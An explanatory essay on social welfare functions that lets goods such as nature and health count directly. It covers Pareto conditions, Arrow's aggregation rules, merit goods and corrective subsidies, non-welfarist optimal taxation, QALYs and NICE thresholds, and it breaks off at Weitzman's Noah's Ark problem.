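# Social welfare functions with goods that count in their own right, and the limits on combining human preferences

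## What is a social welfare function, and how can a good enter it directly?

A social welfare function scores or ranks states of society by how good they are for society as a whole. Welfare economics, which judges policies as well as predicting their effects, uses these functions to assess choices such as how steeply to tax, how much to spend on hospitals and whether to fell a forest. Most economists let the score or ranking depend only on how well off each person is, which makes the function welfarist. Some also let certain goods, such as health, education, fairness and nature, count in their own right, so that one state can be better than another even though no person is better off in it. Both kinds of function have to draw on the interests or wishes of many people who want different things. Procedures for combining those wishes have limits, the most famous of which was proved by the economist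 Kenneth Arrow.

### States, utilities and rankings

A social state is a complete description of a situation that society might be in. Arrow's 1950 article *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* lists what the most precise description would contain: how much of each commodity each person holds, how much labour each person does, how much of each productive resource goes into each kind of production, and the amounts of various collective activities, such as municipal services, diplomacy and "the erection of statues to famous men". The collective activities matter here because they are not in anyone's personal basket of goods. A forest is also part of the description, whether or not anyone ever walks in it.

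Arrow requires any ranking of social states, whether a person's or society's, to be complete and transitive. Complete means that for any states x and y, either x is at least as good as y, or y is at least as good as x, or both, in which case they are tied. Transitive means that comparisons carry over from one pair to the next, so whenever x ranks no lower than y and y ranks no lower than z, x must also rank no lower than z.

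A utility function assigns a number to each state for one person. The number represents either how well off the person is in that state or how highly they rank it. The two can differ, since someone who gives a third of her income to famine relief may rank the resulting state at the top and still be worse off in it. In eighteenth-century moral philosophy, "utility" referred to satisfaction and happiness. *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings* (d'Aspremont, 1985) traces how the economists who followed Vilfredo Pareto came to use it only as a record of what a person would choose, whatever the motive. On that reading, only the order of the numbers matters. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and the numbers 1, 2, 500 describe a person's ranking of three states equally well, so they give no basis for an interpersonal comparison, which is a claim that one person is better off or gains more than another. A profile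 is a list of utility functions or rankings, one for each person.

Two conditions connect a profile with the social ranking, and both carry Pareto's name.

- Weak Pareto: if everyone is better off in x than in y, so that Ui(x) > Ui(y) for every person i, then x is socially better than y.
- Pareto indifference: if everyone is equally well off in x and in y, so that Ui(x) = Ui(y) for every person i, then x and y are socially equally good.

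Weak Pareto ranks one outcome above another only when everyone prefers it. Pareto indifference applies only when everyone is indifferent between two outcomes, and it requires the social welfare function to rank them equally. This second condition keeps goods from entering the function directly, because the two outcomes must rank equally even if one contains more of the good.

### From goods and labour to utilities

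*A Reformulation of Certain Aspects of Welfare Economics* (Burk, 1938) introduced the social welfare function. Abram Burk later changed his surname to Bergson, and the literature calls the function Bergson's. He wanted to derive the conditions for an economic optimum, where no small shift of goods or labour can raise welfare, and to state explicitly the value judgements behind those conditions.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, write a social welfare function as E(x), where x is an allocation, which lists what each person consumes and how much each person works. E assigns a number to every allocation, and only the order of these numbers matters. The definition does not require E to follow anyone's preferences. For example, E could rank allocations by the total amount of bread, or by how many people rest on Sundays.

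The assumption that individual preferences count was an additional step. Bergson's article opens with general conditions for maximum welfare. As Fleurbaey and Mongin point out, he narrows E to functions that satisfy what he called the "Fundamental Value Propositions of Individual Preference" only about eight pages in. Paul Samuelson, who made the function famous in his *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947), called the same assumption "individualism". An indifference curve joins the combinations of goods and work that a person likes equally well. Under Samuelson's condition, social welfare stays the same if a change leaves a person on the same indifference curve, and rises or falls as the person moves to a higher or lower one.

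Suppose a baker is indifferent between working eight hours for ten loaves and working six hours for seven, and nothing changes for anybody else. Then E must give both allocations the same number. An observer who thinks shorter working days are good in themselves has to set that opinion aside when ranking these two allocations, because the baker does not share it.

Apply this to all states and the function changes its form. Take any list of utilities (u1, ..., un) that some state yields. Many different states may yield the same list, but by Pareto indifference E gives all of them the same number. Call this number W(u1, ..., un). Since the same construction works for every attainable list, it follows that

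E(x) = W(U1(x), ..., Un(x)) for every state x.

Conversely, if E has this form, then states with the same utilities get the same number. So Pareto indifference and Samuelson's form W(U1, ..., Un) are equivalent. Goods and labour still affect welfare, but only through the utility functions. Fleurbaey and Mongin add two standard assumptions, that each person cares only about his or her own goods and work and that welfare rises whenever someone gains and nobody loses. They then get W(U1(x1), ..., Un(xn)), which is increasing in every utility. They remark that textbooks often start from this formula, and a reader who meets the function there will not notice that it rests on an assumption someone could reject.

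W has no meaning apart from E. If W = U1 + U2 and an economist decides to measure the first person's utility by its square (taking all utilities to be positive), then W has to become √U1 + U2, and the ranking of states stays the same. Samuelson insisted on this freedom because it let him use utilities that only rank states. But when one person gains and another loses, someone has to make a judgement about distribution or the ranking will have gaps. Samuelson, quoted by d’Aspremont, said that refusing to make this judgement is "like pouring out a glass of water and then refusing to drink". Fleurbaey and Mongin find that both founders wavered on whether the judgement has to be made by comparing utilities. Sometimes they meant a function built from preferences alone, and sometimes one in which the utilities might be comparable.

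The shape of W was also left unspecified. It may be the sum of the utilities, the utility of the worst-off person, or anything in between. W can therefore express a dislike of inequality between people's utilities without a separate good called equality. Fairness in how a decision is made is different, because two procedures may leave everyone with the same utility. Samuelson wrote in 1947 that "any possible opinion is admissible". Fleurbaey and Mongin object that, without a specified shape, the function was useless for making policy decisions.

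If any opinion is admissible, the opinion that some goods matter in themselves should be too, and Samuelson seems to have thought so. In *Abram Bergson*, a memoir of his friend, he calls the individualistic function "a special case that economists like to contemplate" and adds that Bergson's approach left plenty of room for ethical codes that impose duties. His example is a society that votes unanimously for a fair military draft although no young voter would volunteer. The example is imperfect because those voters prefer the draft to having no draft, so a function of their utilities alone could favour it. The memoir is also weak evidence of what Bergson had in mind in 1938, since Samuelson wrote it some 65 years later. But the layout of Bergson's article supports Samuelson's account, since the general function comes first and individual preferences come later. Backhouse, Baujard and Nishizawa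 (2021) provide further evidence of Samuelson's own views, arguing in *Individualism and Ethics* that he attached great importance to ethical judgements beyond welfarism, even though he developed much of the standard theory on an individualist basis.

### One set of people, or every set

Bergson's social welfare function is a ranking of states for one given set of people with the preferences they happen to have. Arrow used the same name for an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns every admissible profile of preferences into such a ranking, much as an electoral system turns votes into a result. He later suggested calling the rule a "constitution", but the shared name still causes confusion.

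Counting ties, there are 13 ways to rank three alternatives, so three people can have 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 different profiles. An aggregation rule with no restriction on its inputs has to return a social ranking for each of them. Samuelson used this figure in 1967 to contrast such a rule with Bergson's approach, which he wrote needs "one and only one" of the 2,197 patterns, though it could be any of them.

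On Fleurbaey and Mongin's account, Samuelson misplaced the contrast between Bergson's project and Arrow's, which lies in whether the ranking for one profile should constrain the ranking for another. Amartya Sen replied in the 1970s that if the one given profile could be any profile, then Bergson's function must exist for each of the 2,197, and a collection of rankings, one per profile, is an aggregation rule. An observer might rank forest policies for a village where people care only about money. If the villagers take up birdwatching next year, Bergson's approach lets the observer start afresh. Arrow's rule must already include a ranking for the birdwatchers, and his conditions tie that ranking to the earlier one. Arrow wrote in 1983 that the dispute gets "its bite" from such consistency conditions.

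The distinction matters because Arrow's theorem is about aggregation rules. It does not automatically apply when an economist ranks states for one actual population. Samuelson guessed that Bergson never received a Nobel prize because non-specialists mistook the theorem for a proof that Bergson's function could not exist.

### Letting a good back in

An extended social welfare function goes part of the way back from W(U1, ..., Un) to Bergson's E(x). It has the form

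F(U1, ..., Un, z),

where z is a good that counts directly as well as through the utilities. The part of F in which z itself appears is the direct term. Economists call any fact about a social state other than the utilities of the people in it non-welfare information, and z is a piece of that.

The derivation of W carries over with one change. Suppose that E meets a weaker condition than Pareto indifference, namely that two states are equally good if everyone is equally well off in both *and* z is the same in both. E then assigns the same number, F(u1, ..., un, z), to all states with the same list of utilities and the same z. The extended form is thus Pareto indifference with an exemption for states that differ in z. The exemption must be fairly narrow for the formula to have any content. If z described the state completely, F would simply be E again and would rule nothing out.

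A small example will serve from here on. Two people care only about money, so that Ui = mi, where mi is the amount that person i has. Let z = 1 if a certain forest stands and z = 0 if it does not, and let

F = U1 + U2 + 3z.

Give each person 10. With the forest, F = 10 + 10 + 3 = 23. Without it, F = 10 + 10 + 0 = 20. Society is better off with the forest by 3, although both people are exactly as well off without it. No welfarist function can rank the states this way, because W(10, 10) is a single number and would have to be larger than itself. F breaks Pareto indifference. It does not break Weak Pareto here, since neither state is better for everyone. (Once keeping the forest costs both people money, the direct term can pull against what they both prefer, which is a more serious matter and comes later.)

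A forest can also matter in two more ordinary ways, which are easy to confuse with the direct term. First, it can be a cause of utility. Visitors come to see the trees and spend money in the village, which makes the villagers richer even though they don't care about trees. Second, people may like the forest to be there and be willing to pay something to keep it, so it appears in their utility functions alongside money. Both are compatible with a purely welfarist function. The numbers below are chosen so that all three cases give the same totals.

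| How the forest matters | Money of each person, with forest | Utility of each person, with forest | Social total with forest | Social total without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a cause: it brings each person 1.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 23 | 20 |
| As an object of taste: Ui = mi + 1.5z | 10 | 11.5 | 23 | 20 |
| Through a direct term: Ui = mi, and F includes 3z | 10 | 10 | 23 | 20 |

We can tell which case holds from the individual utilities, but not from the social totals alone. In the first two rows, both people are better off with the forest, so Weak Pareto requires society to prefer it. In the third row, nobody is better off with the forest, so Weak Pareto does not require that preference.

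When the good comes in degrees, the three ways separate into three terms. Let z now be the area of forest, let each person's money depend on it, and let each utility depend on both money and forest. By the chain rule, the effect on F of a little more forest is

dF/dz = Σ (∂F/∂Ui)(∂Ui/∂mi)(dmi/dz) + Σ (∂F/∂Ui)(∂Ui/∂z) + ∂F/∂z.

The first sum is the forest's contribution as a cause of utility, here through money. The second is its contribution as an object of people's tastes. The last term is the forest's direct contribution to social welfare, which is always zero in a welfarist function.

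Arrow notes that a person with aesthetic feelings gets pleasure from a neighbour's well-kept lawn, and that this differs only slightly from pleasure in one's own, although a free market gives it no direct part in social choice. He lets people rank social states by any standard they think relevant, including equity, and he sees no formal way to distinguish a man's dislike of factory smoke on his own land from his distaste for "heathenism in Central Africa". Arrow considers the choice of which preferences should count to be a value judgement itself. Much concern for nature or justice can therefore enter a social ranking through people's own rankings, without a direct term, but only as long as people have that concern. If they lose interest in the forest, its weight falls to zero in the second row of the table but stays at 3 in the third.

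A good can matter in several ways at once. If both people have the taste in the second row and F also includes 3z, the totals are 26 and 20, and the forest now has a weight of 6. This counts the forest twice if the 3 was a stand-in for people's love of trees, but not if it was meant to express a value that the forest has apart from anyone's liking it.

A welfarist might try to absorb the direct term by redefining each person's true utility as mi + 1.5z, which makes F a plain sum of utilities. But this changes the claim about the two people. They care only about money, yet the new definition counts each of them as better off by 1.5 because of trees to which they are indifferent. d'Aspremont observes that the case for non-welfare information is stronger the more descriptively one understands utility, for example as pleasure or desire. If utility is defined loosely enough, the direct term can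 simply be counted as part of it, so it helps to fix the meaning of Ui before arguing about F.

Arrow wrote that making the social ranking wholly independent of what people value assumes an objective social good in the manner of Plato, and that the modern temperament found such an assumption meaningless. F still depends on what people value, because it responds to every change in U1 and U2, but its direct term is open to the same suspicion. Neither person in the example would give anything to keep the forest, so the 3 cannot come from their preferences, and somebody else has to supply it and give a reason for it.

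## Why might a government value a good more than its citizens do?

Governments often give people goods instead of the money to buy them. A city that serves free school lunches could send parents a cheque instead and let them choose whether to buy lunch. In the 1950s the economist Richard Musgrave noticed that public finance had no name for this kind of spending. Economists already had an argument for government funding of public goods such as national defence. People who do not pay for these goods cannot be excluded from them, so everyone waits for others to pay and the market supplies too little. School lunches do not fit this argument, because a canteen can easily turn away a child without a ticket.

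*Merit goods* (Cserne and Desmarais-Tremblay, 2021) dates Musgrave's term "merit want" to 1957. A merit want is a need that the public authority considers important enough to provide for beyond what consumers would buy for themselves, and the goods that meet such needs became known as merit goods. Musgrave's examples include low-cost housing, health services, the arts and the protection of nature. He also considered demerit goods, such as alcohol and tobacco, which consumers value more than the authority does. With merit goods, the public authority supplies the weight that the two people in the forest example could not, but it still needs a reason for giving the good that weight.

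### Mistaken consumers or a different standard

Merit goods conflict with consumer sovereignty, a term the economist William Hutt popularised in 1936. Desmarais-Tremblay (2016), in *The normative problem of merit goods in perspective*, splits consumer sovereignty into the assumption that people choose rationally and know what is good for them, and the principle that social welfare should take account of everyone's preferences and nothing else. He sorts the defenders of merit goods by which of these they give up.

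Some economists drop only the assumption that people judge their own interests correctly and keep the rest of welfare economics. John Head argued in the 1960s that many people cannot judge the benefits of a merit good correctly, because of ignorance or irrationality. Agnar Sandmo (1983) applied this to risk. In his model, the government respects people's tastes but replaces their estimates of the probabilities with its own, better informed ones. A driver who underestimates the risk of a crash then gets the protection she would have wanted had she known the odds. Kaushik Basu (1976) proposed judging policies by the choices people would make in retrospect, which could justify compulsory schooling if former pupils are glad of it.

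Another explanation is that taxpayers may like to know that poor children eat properly, but care much less about what else the parents might buy with a cheque. The lunch then raises the taxpayers' own utility, and they may support it willingly. Economists call this effect a psychic externality. This explanation does not assume that consumers choose badly. As when people have a taste for the forest, the benefit is already counted in people's utilities, so the social welfare function needs no direct term for the lunch.

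Some arguments openly reject the principle that public spending should follow individual preferences. Gerhard Colm, a long-standing critic of that principle, wanted the public interest to decide which merit wants to satisfy. James Tobin argued in 1970 that every citizen should have a minimum of certain scarce goods, such as medical care, basic shelter and, in wartime, basic food. The philosopher Charles Taylor held that some goods are irreducibly social, meaning that they lose their substance if we describe them as benefits to separate individuals. One of his examples is the French language in Quebec, where the provincial assembly passed a charter of collective rights that takes precedence over choices some individuals might want to make. Nobody in this example needs to be misinformed, since a parent who would rather send her children to an English school may fully understand the consequences.

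Charles McLure, a former student of Musgrave's, rejected the concept of merit goods. He argued that if these goods are defined by their effects on other people, the term is redundant because economists already have the theory of externalities. If providing them means overriding what people want, they have "no place" in a theory of public spending built on individual preferences. McLure thought Musgrave meant the second, and in 1968 he called merit wants "a normatively empty box". James Buchanan had objected in 1960 that the government imposes such goods on people.

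McLure was right that Musgrave could not hold both views, since a direct term breaks Pareto indifference, but this does not show which one he should have given up. Musgrave wrote in 1959 that disallowing all merit wants "is not a sensible view" but gave no philosophical argument for this. Desmarais-Tremblay attributes the omission to the lack, at the time, of an ethical theory that economists could rely on. Musgrave did not want a benevolent despot either. According to Cserne and Desmarais-Tremblay, he thought that policies on merit goods had to be ones the population could accept after ideal deliberation. This gives citizens a role as people who deliberate and vote, rather than as shoppers. Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky made a similar distinction in 1983, arguing that people follow different preferences at the ballot box and in the market.

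### One function for both kinds of reason

Elisha Pazner, who wrote his dissertation under Musgrave, gave merit goods a formula in 1972:

W = W(U1, ..., UH; x),

where U1 to UH are the utilities of H people and x lists how much of each good each person consumes. W rises with every utility, and at least one good also affects W directly. That good is a merit good if more of it raises W at given utilities, and a demerit good if more of it lowers W. This is the extended social welfare function of the previous section with private consumption in the place of the forest. Because x records who consumes what, the government can care about milk for poor children and be indifferent to milk for their teachers. Pazner soon simplified this and let only the total amount of each good count.

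Desmarais-Tremblay suggests that such a non-individualistic function can represent both kinds of justification. The direct term may stand for a benefit that consumers overlook, or for a value that the community recognises whatever its members buy. Pazner accepted only imperfect information as a reason for imposing a choice, although his formula contains nothing about information. Nicholas Baigent showed in 1981 that a function of this form can even arise from individuals, if each person has both tastes and values and both influence their actions. But his proof does not provide a way to tell whether a given function has such a basis.

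Desmarais-Tremblay acknowledges that the formula is too flexible to be much use if everything that helps a human life go well enters W directly. It also doesn't distinguish a good that is social by nature from a private good that a planner would like to hand out. Adding the direct term leaves McLure's question open, since W can represent the weight a government gives to school milk but not whether the government is entitled to give it that weight.

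### The corrective subsidy

Once the government has a direct term, the policy that follows from it is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a consumer's utility is

y + 10x − x²/2,

where x is the number of units of a good that she consumes and y is the money she has left for everything else. Each unit costs 4 to produce and sells for 4. One more unit is worth 10 − x to her, so she goes on buying until 10 − x = 4, which gives x = 6.

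The government accepts this function but adds 2 for each unit she consumes, so its objective is y + 10x − x²/2 + 2x. It values one more unit at 12 − x, and setting this equal to the cost of 4 gives x = 8. It can get her to choose 8 units by paying a subsidy of 2 per unit, which lowers her price to 2, so that she buys until 10 − x = 2. The subsidy costs 2 × 8 = 16, which the government collects through a lump-sum tax, a fixed amount that she owes however much she buys. With an income of 100, the results are as follows.

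| | No subsidy | Subsidy of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Units she buys | 6 | 8 |
| What she pays for them | 24 | 16 |
| Lump-sum tax | 0 | 16 |
| Her utility | 118 | 116 |
| Direct term | 12 | 16 |
| Government's objective | 130 | 132 |

She loses 2 by her own measure, but the direct term gains 4, so the objective rises by 2. She pays the full cost of the two extra units, either at purchase or through the tax. The seventh unit costs her 0.5 more than it is worth to her, and the eighth costs 1.5 more. A ninth would cost her 2.5 more, which exceeds the 2 that the government adds for each unit, so the government stops at 8.

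If every citizen is like her, then all of them are worse off by their own measure, but the government still counts the result as an improvement. This violates Weak Pareto, and a later section shows how general the conflict is.

### Adding value or scaling quantities

The example adds a fixed amount per unit. In 1988, Timothy Besley instead kept the consumer's own utility function and multiplied the quantity of the merit good by a constant θ greater than 1, as if each unit did more for her than she thinks. For a demerit good, θ is less than 1.

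With θ = 2, the government evaluates the same consumer's consumption by y + 10(2x) − (2x)²/2, which is y + 20x − 2x². It values one more unit at 20 − 4x, which equals the price of 4 when x = 4. She buys 6, so the government wants her to consume *less* of the merit good. To achieve this, it has to raise her price to 6 with a tax of 2.

Schroyen identified the general problem in *An alternative way to model merit good arguments*. The scaling method recommends taxing merit goods and subsidising demerit goods whenever demand is inelastic, meaning that a 1 per cent price rise reduces purchases by less than 1 per cent. Our consumer's demand is inelastic at a price of 4, where a 1 per cent price rise reduces her purchases by about 0.67 per cent. If the good cost 8 instead, she would buy 2 units, and a 1 per cent price rise would reduce her purchases by 4 per cent. Besley's government would then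 want her to have 3 units and would pay a subsidy of 1.

Doubling the effect of each unit makes a unit more worthwhile, but the consumer also needs fewer units to get what she wants. When demand is inelastic, the reduced need outweighs the added value, so she wants fewer units overall. This is sensible in some cases. For example, a doctor who knows that a tablet is twice as strong as the patient believes will prescribe fewer tablets. But it is a poor description of a government that wants children to drink more milk. The same method also implies that cigarettes should be subsidised if smokers hardly respond to the price.

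Schroyen's alternative starts from the consumer's willingness to pay, the amount of other goods she would give up for one more unit. The government adds μ(x), the extra amount it thinks she should be willing to pay. For our consumer, μ = 2 gives exactly the objective behind the corrective subsidy, and the direction of the policy no longer depends on how strongly she responds to prices.

Since μ can vary with x, the method also covers a government that cares about only part of what people consume. Schroyen (2009), in *Operational expressions for the marginal cost of indirect taxation*, gives dental care and red wine as examples. The government may want everyone to have a regular check-up but leave further treatment to the patient, or it may accept a little wine but object to more. If our government adds its 2 only for the first seven units, it wants her to buy 7, and a subsidy of 1 is enough.

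Studies of tax reform estimate how much welfare consumers lose when the government raises one more euro by taxing a particular good. The estimated loss is often high for alcohol and tobacco, which suggests lower taxes on them, but researchers quickly qualify that advice. To handle this awkward result in a workable way, Schroyen includes the government's disapproval in the estimate itself, as a gap between the government's willingness to pay for the good and the consumer's.

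### Taxes when the government cannot see who earns what

The lump-sum tax in the example was convenient but unrealistic. A government that wants to redistribute would like to tax people on what they could earn, but it can see only what they do earn. If it taxes high incomes too heavily, a skilled person can work less and pass for an unskilled one. Economists who study optimal taxation look for the best taxes under this constraint, and usually judge them by the utility functions that people themselves act on.

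Kanbur, Pirttilä and Tuomala (2004), in *Non-Welfarist Optimal Taxation and Behavioral Public Economics*, replaced that standard with a separate function for the government. The resulting tax rules have two components. One corrects the difference between the government's evaluation and the citizen's, and would be there even if the government knew everybody's earning ability. The other deals with the missing information and is familiar from the usual theory. For a merit good m, they add a term h(m) to the person's utility, where h rises with m, but ever more slowly. If we leave out the information problem and suppose that everyone is alike, their rule reduces to a tax per unit of

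t = −h′(m)/λ,

where h′(m) is the direct value of one more unit and λ is the value of one more unit of public money. In our example h′ = 2 and λ = 1, so t = −2, the same subsidy as before.

The same structure applies to work. Let s be the extra consumption a person needs in return for earning one more unit of income, and let sᵖ be the amount the government thinks she should need. The correction to her marginal tax rate (the share of the next unit of income that she pays in tax) is proportional to sᵖ − s. In the usual theory, the marginal rate for the highest earner is zero. A puritanical government that thinks people exaggerate the burden of work has sᵖ below s, so it subsidizes the highest earner for earning more. A government that dislikes very high incomes as such charges a positive rate, even though this is Pareto-inefficient.

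Poverty policy is a more common case. A government that only wants to raise the incomes of the poor ignores the leisure they give up when they work more. Kanbur and colleagues find that, if everyone does some work, such a government should set a negative marginal tax rate on the lowest earner, much like the wage subsidy that the United States pays through its earned income tax credit. They warn that the poor may not consider themselves better off as a result, because they also value the leisure they lose.

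Blomquist and Micheletto (2005), in *Optimal Redistributive Taxation When Government's and Agents' Preferences Differ*, examined how far the simple advice to subsidise the merit good holds in such a setting. Their model has skilled and unskilled workers, three goods, an income tax, and taxes or subsidies on two of the goods. They define a merit good by the compensation a consumer needs when its price rises. When the price in our example rises by one cent, the consumer needs about six cents to be as well off as before, because she buys six units. By the government's measure she needs about eight, because she also buys slightly less of a good the government values.

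Even so, the government may tax a merit good. Suppose people with more free time go to the gym more often. A skilled person who works short hours to pass for an unskilled one has plenty of free time, so a tax on gyms discourages this pretence. This benefit can outweigh the government's wish for people to exercise.

The taxes on other goods also change. If the government values swimming, it has a reason to make swimwear cheaper, because people buy the two together, and to make substitutes for swimming more expensive. Blomquist and Micheletto show that the government may even need to subsidize another good more than the merit good itself. María Racionero found in 2001 that the merit good should be subsidized, but her model had only two goods, one of them untaxed by construction, so it could not show these effects on other taxes.

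### When the consumer is mistaken

Suppose instead that each unit of the good improves the consumer's health by an amount she would value at 2, but she does not know this. Her true utility is then y + 12x − x²/2. With an income of 100, it is 130 if she buys 6 units and 132 if she buys 8. The subsidy and the government's objective are the same as before, but the subsidy now makes the consumer herself better off by 2.

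Such a subsidy is welfarist in the sense used here, because the extra 2 is part of her utility. Kanbur and colleagues instead call a policy non-welfarist whenever the government evaluates outcomes with a function other than the one that produced people's choices, so their term includes a tax that corrects a mistake. Their usage makes sense for tax theory, since the formulas are the same whether the government is correcting a mistake or valuing a good in its own right. But the two cases need to be kept separate when the question is whether a good counts in its own right.

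We can tell them apart by asking what the government would do if the consumer's mistake were corrected. If she learns about the health effect and then buys 8 units without help, the government has no further reason to pay the subsidy. If she understands the effect fully, still wants only 6, and the government keeps paying, it is relying on a direct term. Descriptions of merit goods often blur this distinction. Kanbur and colleagues write in one place that consumers disregard the benefit to their health, which may be a mistake, and in another that they do not care about it, which may simply reflect different values.

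Informing people does not always stop them from overconsuming a harmful good. A smoker may know all about lung cancer and smoke anyway. In 2003, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin proposed "sin taxes" on goods that bring pleasure now and harm later, which people overconsume because they give the future too little weight. A cigarette tax is still welfarist if it helps a smoker do what he himself wishes he did, and repeated attempts to quit are some evidence of that wish. The tax is much harder to defend this way if the smoker has thought about it and prefers to smoke.

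Basu's retrospective choices raise a related difficulty, because he includes tastes that change over time. If school gives a pupil a love of books, her later gratitude does not show that she was mistaken as a child about what she wanted then. Kanbur and colleagues call the question of how to infer someone's utility from choices that contain mistakes "serious and extremely difficult", and they leave it aside.

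A tax or subsidy that corrects real mistakes can still harm people who do not make them. Suppose our consumer, who overlooks a benefit of 2 per unit, has a neighbour who gets no such benefit and correctly buys 6 units. Both face the same price, and each pays a lump-sum tax that covers their own subsidy. The subsidy that maximises the sum of their true utilities is 1 per unit, which leads both to buy 7. The mistaken consumer gains 1.5, but her neighbour loses 0.5, even though the objective is welfarist and counts that loss in full. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler's nudges, which change how options are presented but leave people free to choose as before, are meant partly to avoid such losses. For example, a canteen can put fruit at eye level without raising the price of cake.

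## Where do health and nature count in their own right?

Musgrave's merit wants included health services and the protection of nature. Economists in both fields have since gone beyond recommending subsidies and specified what a public body should try to maximise. Health economists count years of healthy life. In conservation, a well-known proposal adds how much people like or use each species to how much the surviving species differ from one another.

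### Measuring health in years

A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is one year in full health. A year in worse health counts for less, down to 0 for a state as bad as being dead. Suppose a patient can expect ten years at a quality of 0.6, or 6 QALYs, and a new drug would give her twelve years at 0.7, or 8.4 QALYs. The drug adds 2.4 QALYs. If it costs £72,000 more than her current treatment, each QALY gained costs £30,000.

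The 0.6 and the 0.7 come from the EQ-5D, the questionnaire that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) prefers when it assesses treatments for England's National Health Service (NHS). Patients rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Researchers separately ask members of the public how good or bad different states of health would be, and use the answers to turn each patient's ratings into a single number. NICE calls this number a "utility value", but it is not the patient's utility Ui, because it covers only her health and reflects the public's view of her condition, which may differ from her own.

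Ranking policies by such a measure is the standard example of extra-welfarism, an approach in health economics associated with Anthony Culyer. In *Welfarism vs. extra-welfarism*, Brouwer, Culyer and colleagues (2008) say that an extra-welfarist may count outcomes other than utility and may let people other than the patients decide what those outcomes are worth. The weights may follow principles that do not rest on anyone's preferences, such as giving more weight to health gains for people who have not yet had a "fair innings". Extra-welfarists may also compare people directly, since we know that a sick person has less health than a healthy one even if we do not know whether she has less utility.

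One reason for counting health separately is that people adapt to poor health. Brouwer and colleagues quote the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who argued that a person who has learned to smile through adversity should not lose his claim to compensation. A man who has grown used to a wheelchair may be as satisfied with life as he was before his accident. A sum of QALYs then gives a reason to treat him, which a sum of satisfactions does not.

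### Health instead of utility, or as well as utility?

Health economists disagree about what should happen to utility once health is in the function. Jeremiah Hurley wrote in 1998 that extra-welfarism replaces utility with health. Culyer had warned in 1990 against discarding either of them. Let hi be person i's health in QALYs. In the simplest case, the two versions are

F = h1 + ... + hn (health instead of utility)

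F = U1 + ... + Un + k(h1 + ... + hn) (health as well as utility),

where k is the weight of the direct term.

Brouwer and colleagues agree with Culyer. They call health maximisation meaningless as a goal for the whole public sector, because money spent on hospitals could have gone to schools or housing, which bring benefits other than health. But they acknowledge that many health economists do treat health itself as the thing to maximise. The second formula is therefore closer to their theory, although much of the practice is closer to the first.

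Brouwer and colleagues also object to describing their approach as a welfarist function with one more good in it, as the legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell did in 2001, since an extra-welfarist may also change the weights or shift attention away from utility altogether. This objection is only partly convincing, because F can do both. If z lists everyone's health and age, F can give more weight to the young, and if F ignores the utilities, it becomes Hurley's version. But the formula cannot show who chose the weights, which matters to Brouwer and colleagues because they want an accountable authority to choose them. They admit that this may make their approach "inherently paternalistic".

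The choice between the two formulas affects decisions. For example, two programmes could cost the same and treat the same five patients. Programme A adds 5 QALYs in total, while Programme B adds 4 and shortens the wait for treatment. Each patient would give up 0.3 of a QALY for the shorter wait, and cares only about QALYs and waiting time.

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| QALYs per patient | 1 | 0.8 |
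| Worth of the shorter wait to each patient, in QALYs | 0 | 0.3 |
| Utility gain per patient | 1 | 1.1 |
| Total QALYs | 5 | 4 |
| Total utility gain | 5 | 5.5 |

All five patients prefer B, but an agency that maximises QALYs picks A. If the agency instead adds health, with weight k, to utility, A scores 5 + 5k and B scores 5.5 + 4k, so it also picks B if k is below 0.5.

The EQ-5D would measure some of the harm of waiting, since people in a queue may be in pain or anxious. It would not record that a patient postponed her wedding because she had no date for her operation. An extra-welfarist could add waiting times to the list of outcomes, and Brouwer and colleagues mention patient satisfaction and the burden on carers as possible additions. The example is therefore a stronger objection to maximising QALYs alone than to extra-welfarism in general.

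### What England pays for a QALY

NICE's manual for its committees (2022, last updated March 2026) sets a range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY gained. Below £25,000, the decision normally rests on cost-effectiveness. Above that, the committee also considers how certain the estimate is, whether the treatment has benefits that the QALY does not capture, and how the treatment affects health inequalities. Above £35,000, the case for the treatment has to be increasingly strong.

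NICE uses a threshold because the NHS has a fixed budget, so paying for a new drug means giving up care for someone else. In its manual, NICE asks for a "net health benefit", which is the QALYs gained minus the QALYs that the same money could produce elsewhere. For the drug above, £72,000 would buy 2.88 QALYs elsewhere at £25,000 each, so paying for the drug would reduce the population's health by 0.48 QALYs. At £35,000 each, the money would buy only about 2.06 QALYs elsewhere, so paying for the drug would increase the population's health by 0.34 QALYs. NICE admits that it does not have complete information about what other care costs and achieves, so the true cost per QALY elsewhere is uncertain.

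NICE's committees can give extra weight to some health gains, for example in severe illness, rather than simply maximising QALYs. They may recommend a treatment even when its unweighted net health benefit is negative. NICE's manual gives an "ethical and moral rationale" for this. For very rare diseases, NICE uses a range of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, so the same money could produce far more health if spent on patients with common illnesses.

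If programmes A and B each cost £120,000, A costs £24,000 per QALY and B costs £30,000. If the committee assesses them separately, A falls below the range and B falls inside it, where the committee could consider B's shorter waits. If the NHS can afford only one of them, the committee has to decide whether B's shorter waits are worth having one fewer QALY.

The present range took effect in April 2026 and replaced one of £20,000 to £30,000. According to NICE, no government had changed the core threshold in the 26 years since NICE was created. NICE expects to approve three to five more medicines a year, on top of about 70. New regulations that came into force on 24 March let ministers direct NICE on its standard threshold (UK government, 2026).

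The stated reasons for the increase were largely about industry. NICE's *Changes to cost effectiveness threshold* (2025) presents it as part of a trade deal with the United States and of the UK's industrial strategy. A QALY maximiser would base the threshold on how much health the NHS gives up when it buys a drug. If the NHS can produce a QALY elsewhere for £20,000, each drug it buys at £35,000 per QALY lowers the total number of QALYs, even if the purchase helps the pharmaceutical industry.

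NICE has also changed how it calculates quality of life. Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, written for the drug industry's trade body, reports that NICE now uses a newer version of the EQ-5D, which offers five possible answers to each question instead of three, and a new set of public valuations. The trade body worries that this will restrict access to some medicines that improve life without prolonging it. It has an interest in raising this concern, but the change shows that the number of QALYs a drug produces depends partly on the scale used.

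### Noah's boarding list

Conservation agencies have a similar budget problem and no agreed unit. Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, imagined Noah with an ark too small for every species. Noah can raise each species' chance of survival up to some limit, at a cost, and his budget is fixed. He maximises

expected diversity + Σ Vj Pj,

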